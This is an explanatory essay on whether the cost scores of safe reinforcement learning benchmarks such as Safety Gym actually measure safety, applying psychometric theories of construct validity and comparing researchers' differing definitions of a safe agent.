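# Construct validity of safety scores in safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

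## What does a safe reinforcement learning benchmark report as safety?

Safe reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that trains agents to do a task without causing harm. Most of the work happens in simulation, on toy robots and virtual vehicles. Researchers compare training methods on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. A safe reinforcement learning benchmark gives an agent one score for the task and another for safety. The safety score is usually a count of events, such as the agent touching an obstacle or driving into a forbidden area.

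Whether such a count measures safety is a question of construct validity. The term comes from psychological testing and means the degree to which evidence and argument support reading a score as a measure of a property that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or, in this case, safety. Judging construct validity here requires knowing what the benchmarks count and why their designers chose to count it.

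### Agents, policies and returns

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error in a real or simulated environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of the environment, chooses an action, and gets a reward, which is a number that rates the result. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In current work, the policy is nearly always a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters.

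An episode is one run from a starting position to a stopping point, and its return is the sum of its rewards. *Part 1* of OpenAI's online course on reinforcement learning also describes a discounted return, in which later rewards weigh less, but benchmark scores are usually the plain sum over a fixed number of steps. The same policy can earn different returns from one episode to the next, because the starting position may vary, the environment may respond unpredictably, and many policies pick their actions partly at random. Training therefore aims for a policy that maximises the *expected* sum of rewards, as *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) formulates it. Researchers estimate that expectation by averaging the returns of many episodes.

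### Why designers added a separate cost

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, so they sometimes try dangerous things. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the benchmark that set the pattern for the field, gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At the start of training, the arm may flail at random and could hit anyone nearby. In a simulator this hurts nobody. But in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the benchmark, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected that simulators would not model things like human behaviour well enough, and that training would move into the real world, where mistakes during learning have real consequences.

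Ray and colleagues raised two objections to building safety into the reward by rewarding the agent for progress and penalizing it for collisions. First, nobody can work out in advance which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to behave unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing at all. OpenAI's announcement illustrates the problem with a small penalty using a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays per collision. If the pay per trip is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. Second, a fixed penalty does not guarantee safety during training, even if it eventually produces a careful driver.

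Ray and colleagues proposed leaving the reward alone and recording harm in a second number, the cost, with a limit on how much of it the agent may accumulate. The designer then chooses the outcome, such as an acceptable rate of collisions, and the algorithm has to find the trade-off that achieves it. They added that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the number further no longer makes the system usefully safer. A limit expresses that point more naturally than a penalty in the reward does.

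Ray and colleagues also drew on systems safety, a branch of engineering, to define what the cost should represent. They took making a system safe to mean avoiding hazards in practice, where hazards are the circumstances that lead to harm. Other researchers have defined a safe agent differently, for example as one whose mistakes are all reversible or one whose returns vary little. Ray and colleagues rejected both as general definitions.

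Ray and colleagues acknowledged that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that an error in it can leave an agent unsafe however well it respects the limit. Critics could therefore say that a separate cost only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. Ray and colleagues answered that designers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn reward functions, and that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" should transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular widget. They may well be right about how to obtain good cost functions, but their answer does not establish whether the hand-written ones in a given benchmark are good.

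### The constrained problem

The formal version of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent in an environment, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained kind adds a cost *c* at each step beside the reward *r*, and a budget *d*. For episodes of *T* steps, the problem is to find the policy that will

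maximise E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T]  subject to  E[*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*_T] ≤ *d*,

where E stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. In words: earn as much as possible, provided that the average episodic cost stays within the budget.

The constraint applies to an average, so a policy can meet it without staying within the budget in every episode. If the budget is 25, a policy that incurs a cost of exactly 25 in every episode meets the constraint, and so does one that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang et al., 2022) lists other kinds of constraint, including a probabilistic one that requires an episode's total cost to stay within the budget with at least a chosen probability. If that probability were 95%, the first policy would pass and the second would fail.

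Average cost has nevertheless remained the norm. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs on graphics processors for speed, describes a bound on expected cumulative cost as the most widely adopted approach and uses it for that reason. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, November 2026) also defines success as meeting a mean-cost budget, and reports that its agents did so in all six settings tested.

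### Safety Gym and its successor

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, turned the CMDP into a set of concrete tasks in which a simulated robot has to cross a cluttered floor. The three robots are Point, which can only turn and drive forwards or backwards; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. The three tasks are Goal, where the robot must reach a target spot and a new target appears elsewhere each time it arrives; Button, where it must press whichever of several buttons lights up; and Push, where it must push a box into a target area.

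The dangers come from the clutter around the robot. Hazards are circles on the floor with no physical substance, and the robot incurs a cost for being inside one. Vases are small blocks that represent fragile objects, pillars are rigid and immovable, and gremlins are objects that move quickly. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. By default, the cost is 1 on any step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 on every other step. The benchmark tasks use this single indicator for all sources of danger, so touching a vase while inside a hazard still gives a cost of 1.

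Each combination of robot and task has three levels. Level 0 has no dangers and is used for debugging. Levels 1 and 2 are progressively more cluttered and make up the 18 environments intended for measuring safety. The layout changes at random at the start of every episode so that an agent cannot memorise one safe route.

The cost counts time steps rather than incidents, so a robot that drives into a hazard and stays for thirty steps accumulates a cost of 30, while one that clips the edges of ten hazards for one step each accumulates 10. Severity doesn't affect the cost either, since a slow brush against a vase and a hard collision with a pillar both add 1 per step. An object counts as dangerous only if the designers listed it as such. At Level 1 of the Goal task, the floor holds eight hazards and one vase, but according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation, the vase "does not participate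 in the cost calculation", so the robot can knock it around without adding to the cost. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and disturbing a vase does add to the cost.

Episodes in the original experiments last 1,000 steps, and the budget is 25. A robot can therefore spend an average of 2.5% of its time doing something counted as unsafe in the benchmark and still keep to the budget. The budget is not part of the environments. Ray and colleagues thought the human designer of each system should set it. They used 25 for their own tests, and later researchers adopted that number.

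Safety Gym is now mostly of historical interest as software. Its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, dates its last code change to November 2021, and it relies on a physics simulator interface that has been unsupported since that year. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt it on current software and enlarged it. They kept the three robots and three tasks, added new robots and both camera-based and multi-agent tasks, and tested 16 algorithms across 54 environments. They also widened what counts as a cost. In one family of tasks, the agent incurs a cost for moving too fast. In another, a robotic hand incurs a cost whenever a finger joint bends more than 10 degrees from its neutral position, although the joint can physically reach 20. They kept the budget of 25, which Tomilin and colleagues also use.

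### Three numbers, and one episode

Ray and colleagues proposed to report three figures:

- the average return, which measures the task;
- the average episodic cost, which is the quantity the budget limits;
- the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs incurred during training divided by the total number of training steps.

The first two describe a policy at one point in training, usually the end, while the third covers all of the agent's training up to that point.

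An invented episode shows how they work. Take the Point robot on the Goal task at Level 1. The reward at each step is the distance by which the robot has come closer to the target (negative if it has moved away), plus a bonus on arrival. Say the bonus is 1, and that the robot reaches eight targets, closing a distance of 1.5 on each and arriving at the last one just as the episode ends. Its return is 8 × 1.5 + 8 × 1 = 20. Meanwhile this happens:

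| What the robot does | Steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drives straight across a hazard | 12 | 12 |
| Clips the edge of a second hazard | 3 | 3 |
| Pushes the vase out of its way | 5 | 0 |
| Turns around inside a third hazard | 20 | 20 |
| Moves over open floor | 960 | 0 |
| **Whole episode** | **1,000** | **35** |

The episodic cost is 35, which is 10 over the budget. The budget applies to the average cost across episodes, so this episode does not by itself make the policy a failure. If three further episodes with the same policy have costs of 10, 0 and 15, the average is 60 ÷ 4 = 15, and the policy counts as safe under the benchmark.

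To calculate the cost rate, suppose the episode came near the end of a training run of 10 million steps, the length Ray and colleagues used for this robot, and that the run's total cost was 400,000. The cost rate is then 400,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.04, or an average cost of 40 per 1,000-step episode. The budget of 25 per episode corresponds to a rate of 25 ÷ 1,000 = 0.025, so the agent ended up within its budget even though its average cost during training was well above it.

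Ray and colleagues called their choice of the cost rate "potentially controversial" and defended it mainly on the ground that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events happened. They conceded that a run whose episodes swing between a cost of 0 and a cost of 80 has the same rate as one that stays at 40, even though the unstable run is worse.

Average episodic cost works as a pass mark when agents are compared. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the cost budget below every agent that stays within it, and they compare the agents within budget on return and cost rate. Tomilin and colleagues award a "win" to the method with the highest reward among those with a cost below 25. A policy that averages 24 and one that averages 2 both pass, and the lower average earns no further credit.

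Many of the methods tested on these benchmarks are Lagrangian. They train the policy to maximize its return minus a penalty, which is a multiplier λ times the amount by which the average episodic cost exceeds the budget. The method raises λ while the cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under budget, so that training ideally settles on a policy whose average cost equals the budget rather than zero. (In the car example, this means adjusting the collision fine until the accident rate is acceptable.) PPO-Lagrangian, which adds such a penalty to the widely used algorithm PPO, is a standard baseline in Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX.

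The average episodic cost of 15 in the example might mostly reflect hazard avoidance, with the robot detecting dangerous areas and steering around most of them. It might instead mostly reflect consistency, if the robot's episodes all turn out much alike and no disastrous ones raise the average. Or it might mostly reflect how the robot performs its task, since a robot that lingers in an empty corner will meet few hazards without avoiding any. The benchmark reports 15 in each case, so the score alone doesn't distinguish between these properties.

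## What must be shown before a score counts as a measure of safety?

A high score on a psychological questionnaire might mean that a person is anxious, ambitious, or inclined to tick "yes" to everything, and nobody can observe these traits directly to check. In the 1950s, psychologists worked out how to choose between such interpretations, and most of their method also applies to trained agents.

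### Constructs and the relations around them

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that researchers suppose people to have and expect to see reflected in test performance. Not every score needs a construct. For example, an employer who finds that a test with wooden blocks picks out good workers can use it without asking what it measures. Construct validity becomes an issue when people don't accept any single outcome or list of contents as a complete definition of the property being measured. Safety is such a property because, although collisions are highly relevant to it, few people would define a safe robot as one that doesn't collide with things.

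Cronbach and Meehl illustrated their method with an invented test, X. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they show no such tendency.) X may therefore measure proneness to anxiety, but it may instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students have more reason to sweat over a failed exam. To decide between these explanations, the researcher looks at what else X correlates with. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt a student's thinking. It hardly correlates with social class or career aims, although a measure of ambition should. Taken together, these correlations fit anxiety but not ambition.

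They called such a system of expected relations a nomological network. Some of the relations may link one construct to another, but at least some have to involve things that people can observe. For hazard avoidance in a navigation task, a small network could contain these predictions:

- An agent's cost rises when its sensors stop showing it where the hazards are.
- The agent takes a longer route when a hazard lies between it and the target.
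- Differences in cost between agents do not come down mainly to how far each one drives.

A robot that keeps its cost low by lingering in a corner would break all three.

According to Cronbach and Meehl, a failed prediction has three possible explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment tested the prediction poorly. Suppose researchers hide the hazards from a robot's sensors and its cost stays the same. The cost may not reflect avoidance at all. The robot may instead avoid hazards in a way the theory overlooked, such as keeping to ground it has already crossed safely. Or a second sensor may still have detected the hazards. Researchers would need another experiment to find out which explanation is correct.

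Cronbach and Meehl also showed how to put rough bounds on the share of a test's variation that reflects the construct. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the same test correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, then 0.60² = 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that creativity explains, which puts that share between 36% and 84%. The same calculation applies to a cost score. If, across a set of agents, cost correlated 0.7 with distance driven, and hazard avoidance is by definition independent of distance, then about half the variation in cost (0.7² = 49%) would reflect something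 other than avoidance.

In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists follow the advice to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Reinforcement learning researchers who skip this step are not unusual, but their scores are still hard to interpret.

### Kinds of evidence

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of evidence for an interpretation of a score, and call most of them validities. The weakest is face validity, which means that the score looks reasonable to people who read how it works. A cost of 1 for every step inside a marked danger zone clearly has face validity. Safety-Gymnasium's 10-degree limit on finger joints is harder to recognise as a safety measure. Either impression may be wrong. For example, an engineer might have a good mechanical reason for the joint limit.

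Content validity is the extent to which a test covers the relevant situations. To achieve it, a tester has to define the whole range of those situations and sample from it systematically. Level 1 of Safety Gym's Goal task has a gap in coverage because hitting the vase adds no cost, so the score leaves out damage to fragile objects.

For criterion validity, researchers compare the score with an outcome that people already care about. They might train twenty policies in simulation, run them on physical robots, and check whether the policies with lower simulated cost hit fewer things. This would be strong evidence, but the criterion can also be flawed. Cronbach and Meehl imagine judging a new test against a psychiatrist's ratings of "compulsive rigidity", when the psychiatrist has rated an easy-going patient as rigid mainly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. A collision count from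 a real warehouse is similarly flawed because it depends on how many people were walking about that day.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced convergent and discriminant evidence, using a matrix of correlations between several traits, each measured in several ways. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same thing. Researchers compute both average cost and the safety probability (the share of episodes with no unsafe event) from the same cost signal, so any fault in that signal affects both. A better comparison would be between average cost and the judgments of people who watch recordings of the robot and have never seen its cost.

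Discriminant evidence shows that a score differs from measures of other things. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that a test can fail by correlating too highly with something it should be distinct from. Their classic example is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, while each correlated 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching subtest of general mental alertness, so there was little sign that social intelligence was a separate trait. Similarly, Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the "capabilities" some researchers had extracted statistically from language-model scores often tracked model size. In safe reinforcement learning, the obvious concern is that a safety score may mainly measure how active an agent is. If ranking agents by cost gave the same order as ranking them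 by distance driven, the cost ranking would add little information.

Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, whereas validity requires agreement between methods as different as possible. The natural way to check reliability for a trained policy is to run more episodes. Suppose the costs of single episodes have a standard deviation of 40. The average over *n* episodes then has a standard error of 40/√*n*, which is 4 for 100 episodes and 0.4 for 10,000. An average of 24 over 100 episodes could easily belong to a policy whose true average exceeds the budget of 25, while the same average over 10,000 episodes would be fairly convincing evidence that the policy is within budget. More episodes make the estimate of average cost more precise, but they can't correct a cost function that ignores the vase.

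An unstable score isn't always a sign of bad measurement, either. Cronbach and Meehl noted that high stability can count for or against an interpretation of a score, depending on the theory of the construct. Suppose a researcher trains an agent twice with the same algorithm and gets average costs of 5 and 60. If each average comes from enough episodes, both scores are accurate for their policies. The difference arises because the algorithm produces different policies on different training runs. A single number published as the algorithm's safety is therefore unreliable, and running more test episodes won't fix that.

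### Messick against Borsboom

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", never a test. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, built on this by treating validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and reasoning support what people conclude from a score and what they do with it. The same test can support one conclusion but not another. Messick also wrote, in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none". The American testing profession's Standards similarly tie validity to particular interpretations and proposed uses in their opening definition, quoted in *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021).

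Messick named two main ways a score can fail to measure a property. In construct underrepresentation, the test misses part of the property. In construct-irrelevant variance, something outside the property affects the score, as when a history exam is so wordy that poor readers lose marks. Both can happen in one navigation task. A cost that ignores the vase underrepresents safety. The four-legged Doggo might stumble into hazards because walking is difficult, even if its policy directs it away from them. Messick warned that people often dispute what counts as irrelevant. Doggo's clumsiness is irrelevant to whether its policy can detect hazards, but it matters to the safety of people near the robot.

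More controversially, Messick also counted the consequences of using a test as part of its validity. He held that bad consequences count against validity only if they arise from a flaw in the measurement, and that any that follow from an accurate measurement are a policy problem.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought all this far too complicated. They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury expand or contract. Validity is then a fact about the test and the world, so a test can be valid even if nobody has gathered evidence that it is. Neither condition involves the consequences of using the test or degrees of validity. They wanted researchers to study the process by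 which an attribute affects the score rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes.

The two theories lead to different requirements for a cost score. A follower of Messick would first ask what the score is for, because clearing a robot to work near people requires far stronger evidence than choosing between two training algorithms. For each use, the researcher would have to argue that the cost covers the important dangers and that other things, such as clumsiness, don't distort it. They would also have to examine how the score affects research. For example, reducing the cost further below the budget earns no extra credit, so a researcher who wants to win has no reason to do it.

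A follower of Borsboom would ask what safety is in a policy, and whether it is a single attribute. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked this about a language-model safety score and found that the score did not isolate a single attribute. If the attribute is, for example, the policy's sensitivity to nearby hazards, the researcher would have to change that sensitivity while holding the robot, the layout and the policy's task skill as constant as possible, and show that the cost changes in response.

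Messick and Borsboom differ less in practice than their dispute suggests. Messick thought that studying the processes behind test responses directly was possibly the most illuminating kind of evidence, so he would have welcomed Borsboom's experiment. Such experiments are also much easier on a simulated robot than on a person, because researchers can block its sensors, retrain it and replay the same episode many times. But only Messick's theory addresses whether a score justifies a particular use. A cost score may respond to hazard avoidance exactly as it should and still be a poor reason for letting a robot into a hospital. Since researchers use one cost score to support several kinds of claim, Messick's approach of judging each claim separately seems to suit benchmarks better, with Borsboom's causal test as the best single piece of evidence.

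### From the word "safety" to a number

Neither theory tells a benchmark designer where in the work a mistake is likely to creep in. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer a framework that does, adapted from political science. They wrote it for generative AI but note that it also works for other machine learning systems. It has four levels. The background concept is everything that people mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, including which observable things to record and how to combine them. The instrument is the procedure that does the recording, and the measurements are the numbers that come out. Here are the four levels for safety in Safety Gym's navigation tasks:

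| Level | Safety in a navigation task |
|---|---|
| Background concept | The robot does not hurt people, break things or damage itself; it behaves predictably; its mistakes can be undone; someone can stop it |
| Systematised concept | The robot avoids hazards, which here means that it spends little time in marked areas or in unsafe contact with objects |
| Instrument | Simulator code that gives a cost of 1 on each step with an unsafe event, adds up the costs over 1,000 steps and averages them over episodes |
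| Measurement | An average episodic cost of 15 |

Each step down the table involves choices. The step from background concept to definition drops predictability, reversibility and the ability to stop the robot. That may be sensible, but it is a choice about what safety means, and Wallach and colleagues argue that people without programming skills should be able to take part in such choices. An accident investigator could have useful views on what to include, but would probably never discover that choice by reading simulator code.

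The same step also determines how events add up, which Wallach and colleagues discuss under structural validity. Counting time steps suits dangers such as heat or radiation, where harm grows with exposure, better than collisions with a person, where most of the harm may come at first contact. Whether one long stay in a hazard is as bad as many brief touches depends on what the hazard represents.

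Other mistakes arise in translating the definition into code. If the definition includes damage to fragile objects but the program doesn't count damage to the vase, the program doesn't implement the definition. A programmer also has to make smaller decisions, such as whether a robot enters a hazard when its centre crosses the line or when its edge does. A wide robot may get quite different costs under the two rules.

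The researcher also has to choose what to test on. In Safety Gym, the average describes performance across random layouts of one kind. It doesn't measure performance on a floor with twice as many hazards, or with hazards of a shape the agent never encountered in training.

Wallach and colleagues' main complaint is that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Without a definition in between, nobody can tell whether a surprising score comes from a flawed concept of safety or from faulty code. Safety Gym does better because it provides a definition, but that definition doesn't specify how much worse one hazard is than another, so the flat cost of 1 treats them all as equally bad by default.

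### What a review of language-model benchmarks found

The largest study of how benchmark designers handle these matters concerns language models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened them down to 522. A team of 29 experts then read the remainder, kept 445 papers that introduced a benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each. Their main findings were:

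- 78.2% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
- 61.2% treated the thing measured as a composite of several parts.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The percentages are approximate. When reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.524 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 53.4% is also generous, because it includes papers that only argued that their tasks were realistic. Still, only a very large coding error could raise the 16% for statistical testing to an acceptable level.

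The review did not cover safe reinforcement learning benchmarks, so none of these numbers apply to them, and several of the problems behind the numbers don't arise there. Language-model benchmarks often have to extract an answer from free text and match it against a key, so a model can lose marks for bad formatting, whereas a simulator reads the robot's position directly. Language models may also have seen the test questions during training, which makes a good score suspect. A Safety Gym agent is supposed to train on the same kind of layout it is tested on, so the question there is how far the result extends to other kinds.

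Bean and colleagues' advice applies to safe reinforcement learning better than their statistics do. They recommend defining the phenomenon precisely, measuring its parts separately, and controlling for other abilities that affect the score. Because Safety Gym uses a single indicator for all dangers, two agents with the same average cost might have different faults. Separate counts for each kind of object would reveal this, and the simulator already has the information. Reporting uncertainty is also easier here than for language models, because researchers can generate more layouts to get more test cases.

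### Is a benchmark just a contest?

Many engineers would object that a benchmark is simply a contest with fixed rules, won by whoever gets the best number. Kearns traces this approach to the "common task" method, which the American defence research agency DARPA adopted in the late 1980s. Under this method, everyone trains on the same data, and success means accurate predictions on a separate test set. It has served machine learning very well without requiring researchers to agree first on what intelligence is. By the same reasoning, Safety Gym poses a well-defined mathematical problem, and one algorithm can be better than another at solving it, whatever "safety" may mean.

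This is right as far as it goes, and Cronbach and Meehl would have agreed. Someone who accepts a set of operations as an adequate definition of what they want to measure has no construct left to validate. Yu and colleagues claim that their agents kept to a mean-cost budget, and anyone can check this without a theory of safety by running the agents and adding up the costs.

Calling an agent "safe" because its average cost was below 25 turns a result from a simulator into a claim about what the agent would do around things that can break or get hurt. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, observes that a shared noun easily hides such a gap. For example, people assume that a benchmark score transfers to a law firm because both involve "legal tasks". Branford and Kraft (2026) argue more generally in *The Benchmark Trap* that AI benchmarks turn a limited technical performance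 into public evidence of things like "safety". Safe reinforcement learning invites this reading because its researchers usually justify the work by pointing to robots and cars that could injure people, so they can hardly say that their results are only about a simulated cost.

A researcher who holds the contest view can simply replace "safety" with "constraint satisfaction" throughout the paper. Anyone who keeps the word "safety" needs to give evidence that the score measures it, and to say which meaning of safety the evidence supports. Cronbach and Meehl imagined two psychologists who study aggressiveness, one of whom means open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. The evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the first that it doesn't. Two researchers could disagree about the same cost scores in this way if one thinks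 a safe agent stays away from hazards and the other thinks its returns vary little.

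## What have researchers meant by a safe agent?

Researchers were using the word "safe" in several ways long before Safety Gym appeared. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, defined the field as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints". The "and/or" makes the definition wide enough to cover both stopping a robot from hitting people and stopping an advertising system from earning less than the one it replaces. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, call safety "an overloaded term" in reinforcement learning.

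A survey has to cover what people actually do, so the breadth is understandable. But García and Fernández also sorted the literature by technique, which hides differences in meaning. One of their categories contains methods that maximise

E[*R*] − *β* × *ω*,

where *R* is the return of an episode, *ω* is some measure of risk, and *β* is a number that expresses how much the designer cares about risk. In some of these methods *ω* is the variance of the return. In others it is the probability that the agent ends up in an error state, such as a crashed helicopter. The formula is the same, but variance measures how much episodes differ from one another, while the probability measures how often something goes wrong.

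### Hazard avoidance

Under the most literal definition, a person labels some states of the environment as unsafe, and an agent is safe if it never enters them. Ray and colleagues, whose own definition is similar, credit this one to Hans and colleagues (2008).

"Never" is a strict requirement, and researchers have often relaxed it. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common ways to write a safety constraint. If *N* is the number of steps that an agent spends in unsafe states during an episode, and *ξ* is a limit that the designer chooses, the main options for hazard avoidance come down to these:

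- never: P(*N* = 0) = 1
- in few episodes: P(*N* ≥ 1) ≤ *ξ*
- for few steps on average: E[*N*] ≤ *ξ*

Safety Gym's cost limit has the same form as the last of these, but it counts unsafe events instead of unsafe states and is set at 25. Other constraints in the survey apply to each step separately, which suits a car on a road where the speed limit changes.

The probability that an episode contains an unsafe step, P(*N* ≥ 1), can't be larger than the average number of unsafe steps, E[*N*], because every such episode has an *N* of at least 1. Wachi and colleagues point out that Ono and colleagues used this inequality in 2015 to replace a constraint on the probability, which is hard to handle directly, with one on the average. Keeping the average at or below 0.05, for example, ensures that at most 5% of episodes contain an unsafe step. A limit of 25 on the average doesn't constrain the probability,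 which is never above 1.

A shield enforces hazard avoidance by removing dangerous actions from the agent's choices. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) built shields for agents that learn only from recorded data. Their method uses the data to estimate a range for the probability of each transition between states. It then assumes the worst values within those ranges and blocks any action that would leave the agent's best chance of reaching a target state without first entering an unsafe one too low. The shield allowed a failure probability of up to 20% in three of their four benchmarks, but only 1% in a Pac-Man-like maze. In their randomly generated environments, many actions carry some chance of eventually leading into a trap, so there may be no policy that avoids traps with certainty.

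Two related ideas of safety concern the lasting effects of an agent's actions. Moldovan and Abbeel called an agent safe if it can get back to where it started with at least a chosen probability, so that its mistakes are reversible. A crashed helicopter fails this test because it can't take off again by itself. Ray and colleagues objected that the test also rules out good irreversible actions. For example, it would rule out removing a tumour, which a surgical robot can't put back. Krakovna and colleagues studied side effects, meaning damage that an agent does because nothing in its task discourages it. The vase in Level 1 of Safety Gym's Goal task is an example.

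### Low variance and risk aversion

For many researchers, the danger lies in the return itself. Even the policy with the highest possible average return can have terrible episodes, because the environment is partly random. These researchers call an agent safer if its returns vary less or if its worst returns are better. Three typical formulas are:

- variance penalty: maximise E[*R*] − *β* × Var(*R*)
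- variance limit: maximise E[*R*] subject to Var(*R*) ≤ *α*
- worst case: maximise the lowest return that the policy can produce

Var(*R*) is the average squared distance between an episode's return and the mean return, and *α* is a limit the designer sets. García and Fernández trace the variance penalty to Markowitz's 1952 work on choosing investments, where a bad outcome means a low return.

García and Fernández illustrate the worst-case formula with an example by Heger. If we leave out a small term that both policies share, one policy has an average return of 311 but can fall to 44, and the other always gets 310. The first has the higher average, but the worst-case formula favours the second, which averages 1 point less and gets 266 more in the worst case. That seems a sensible trade here, but the formula would favour the same policy even if the bad outcome happened once in a billion episodes.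 For this reason, they consider it too restrictive in general. Conditional value at risk, the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, is less extreme.

Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, had a slightly different idea, namely that a safe agent seeks out states in which it can predict the effects of its actions. Ray and colleagues cite their work as an example of treating the avoidance of high-variance outcomes as safety, but Gehring and Precup didn't measure the variance of the return. They used the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the value that the agent expected from an action and its revised estimate one step later:

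*δ* = *r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Here *r* is the reward, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated value of taking action *a* in state *s*, the primes mark the next state and action, and *γ* discounts future rewards. They defined the "controllability" of a state and action as minus the average size of this error, C(*s*, *a*) = −E[|*δ*|]. The agent then picks the action with the highest *Q* + *ω*C, where *ω* is now the weight on controllability, so a larger *ω* favors more predictable actions.

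Their first experiment shows that safety in this sense can be far from avoiding harm. An agent crosses an 18 × 18 grid to reach a goal. Each ordinary step has a reward of −1, while a step out of a "slippery" patch has a random reward, spread evenly between −12 and 10. The random reward also averages −1, so the patches are less predictable than the rest of the grid but no worse on average. With the controllability term, the agent learned faster and its returns varied less. Gehring and Precup describe it as moving towards safer parts of the environment, but the only harm in the slippery patches is an occasional low reward, which occasional high rewards offset.

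Gehring and Precup also tried the method on a simulated helicopter that has to hover in random wind, where instability can end in a crash. Agents that preferred predictable states learned much faster. Predictability and hazard avoidance plausibly go together in such a task. However, they warned that a preference for "easy" states can also steer the agent away from the best solution.

### Task performance

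In safe policy improvement, an agent is safe if it does its job at least about as well as the one it replaces. The typical user already has a working controller, such as one for a gas turbine, and a record of what it did. The user wants to train a better policy from that record without trying dangerous actions on the turbine, and to be confident that the new policy isn't worse.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, call a learning algorithm safe if

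P(*ρ*(*π*) < *ρ*₋) ≤ *δ*,

where *π* is the policy that the algorithm returns, *ρ*(*π*) is its expected return, *ρ*₋ is a baseline that the user sets, and *δ* is now the probability of failure that the user accepts. Their algorithm uses a fifth of the data to find a promising policy and the rest to calculate a lower confidence bound on its return. If the bound is at or above the baseline, the algorithm returns the policy, and otherwise it reports that it found no solution. One of their tests was a digital marketing problem with data from a large company. The method is just as useful there as on a turbine, which shows that this kind of safety doesn't depend on anything physically dangerous.

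Thomas and colleagues also define a safe policy, and they specify that the term describes what one can believe about the policy from the available data, rather than the policy itself. The same policy can therefore fail the test and later pass it because more data came in, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Hazard avoidance is different, because collecting more recordings of a robot doesn't change whether it hits people.

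Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, likewise consider a policy safe if it is certain to improve on the baseline's performance. A recent version of the condition, in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025), is

P(*V*(new policy) ≥ *V*(old policy) − *ζ*) > 1 − *δ*,

where *V* is expected return and *ζ* is a loss that the user will tolerate.

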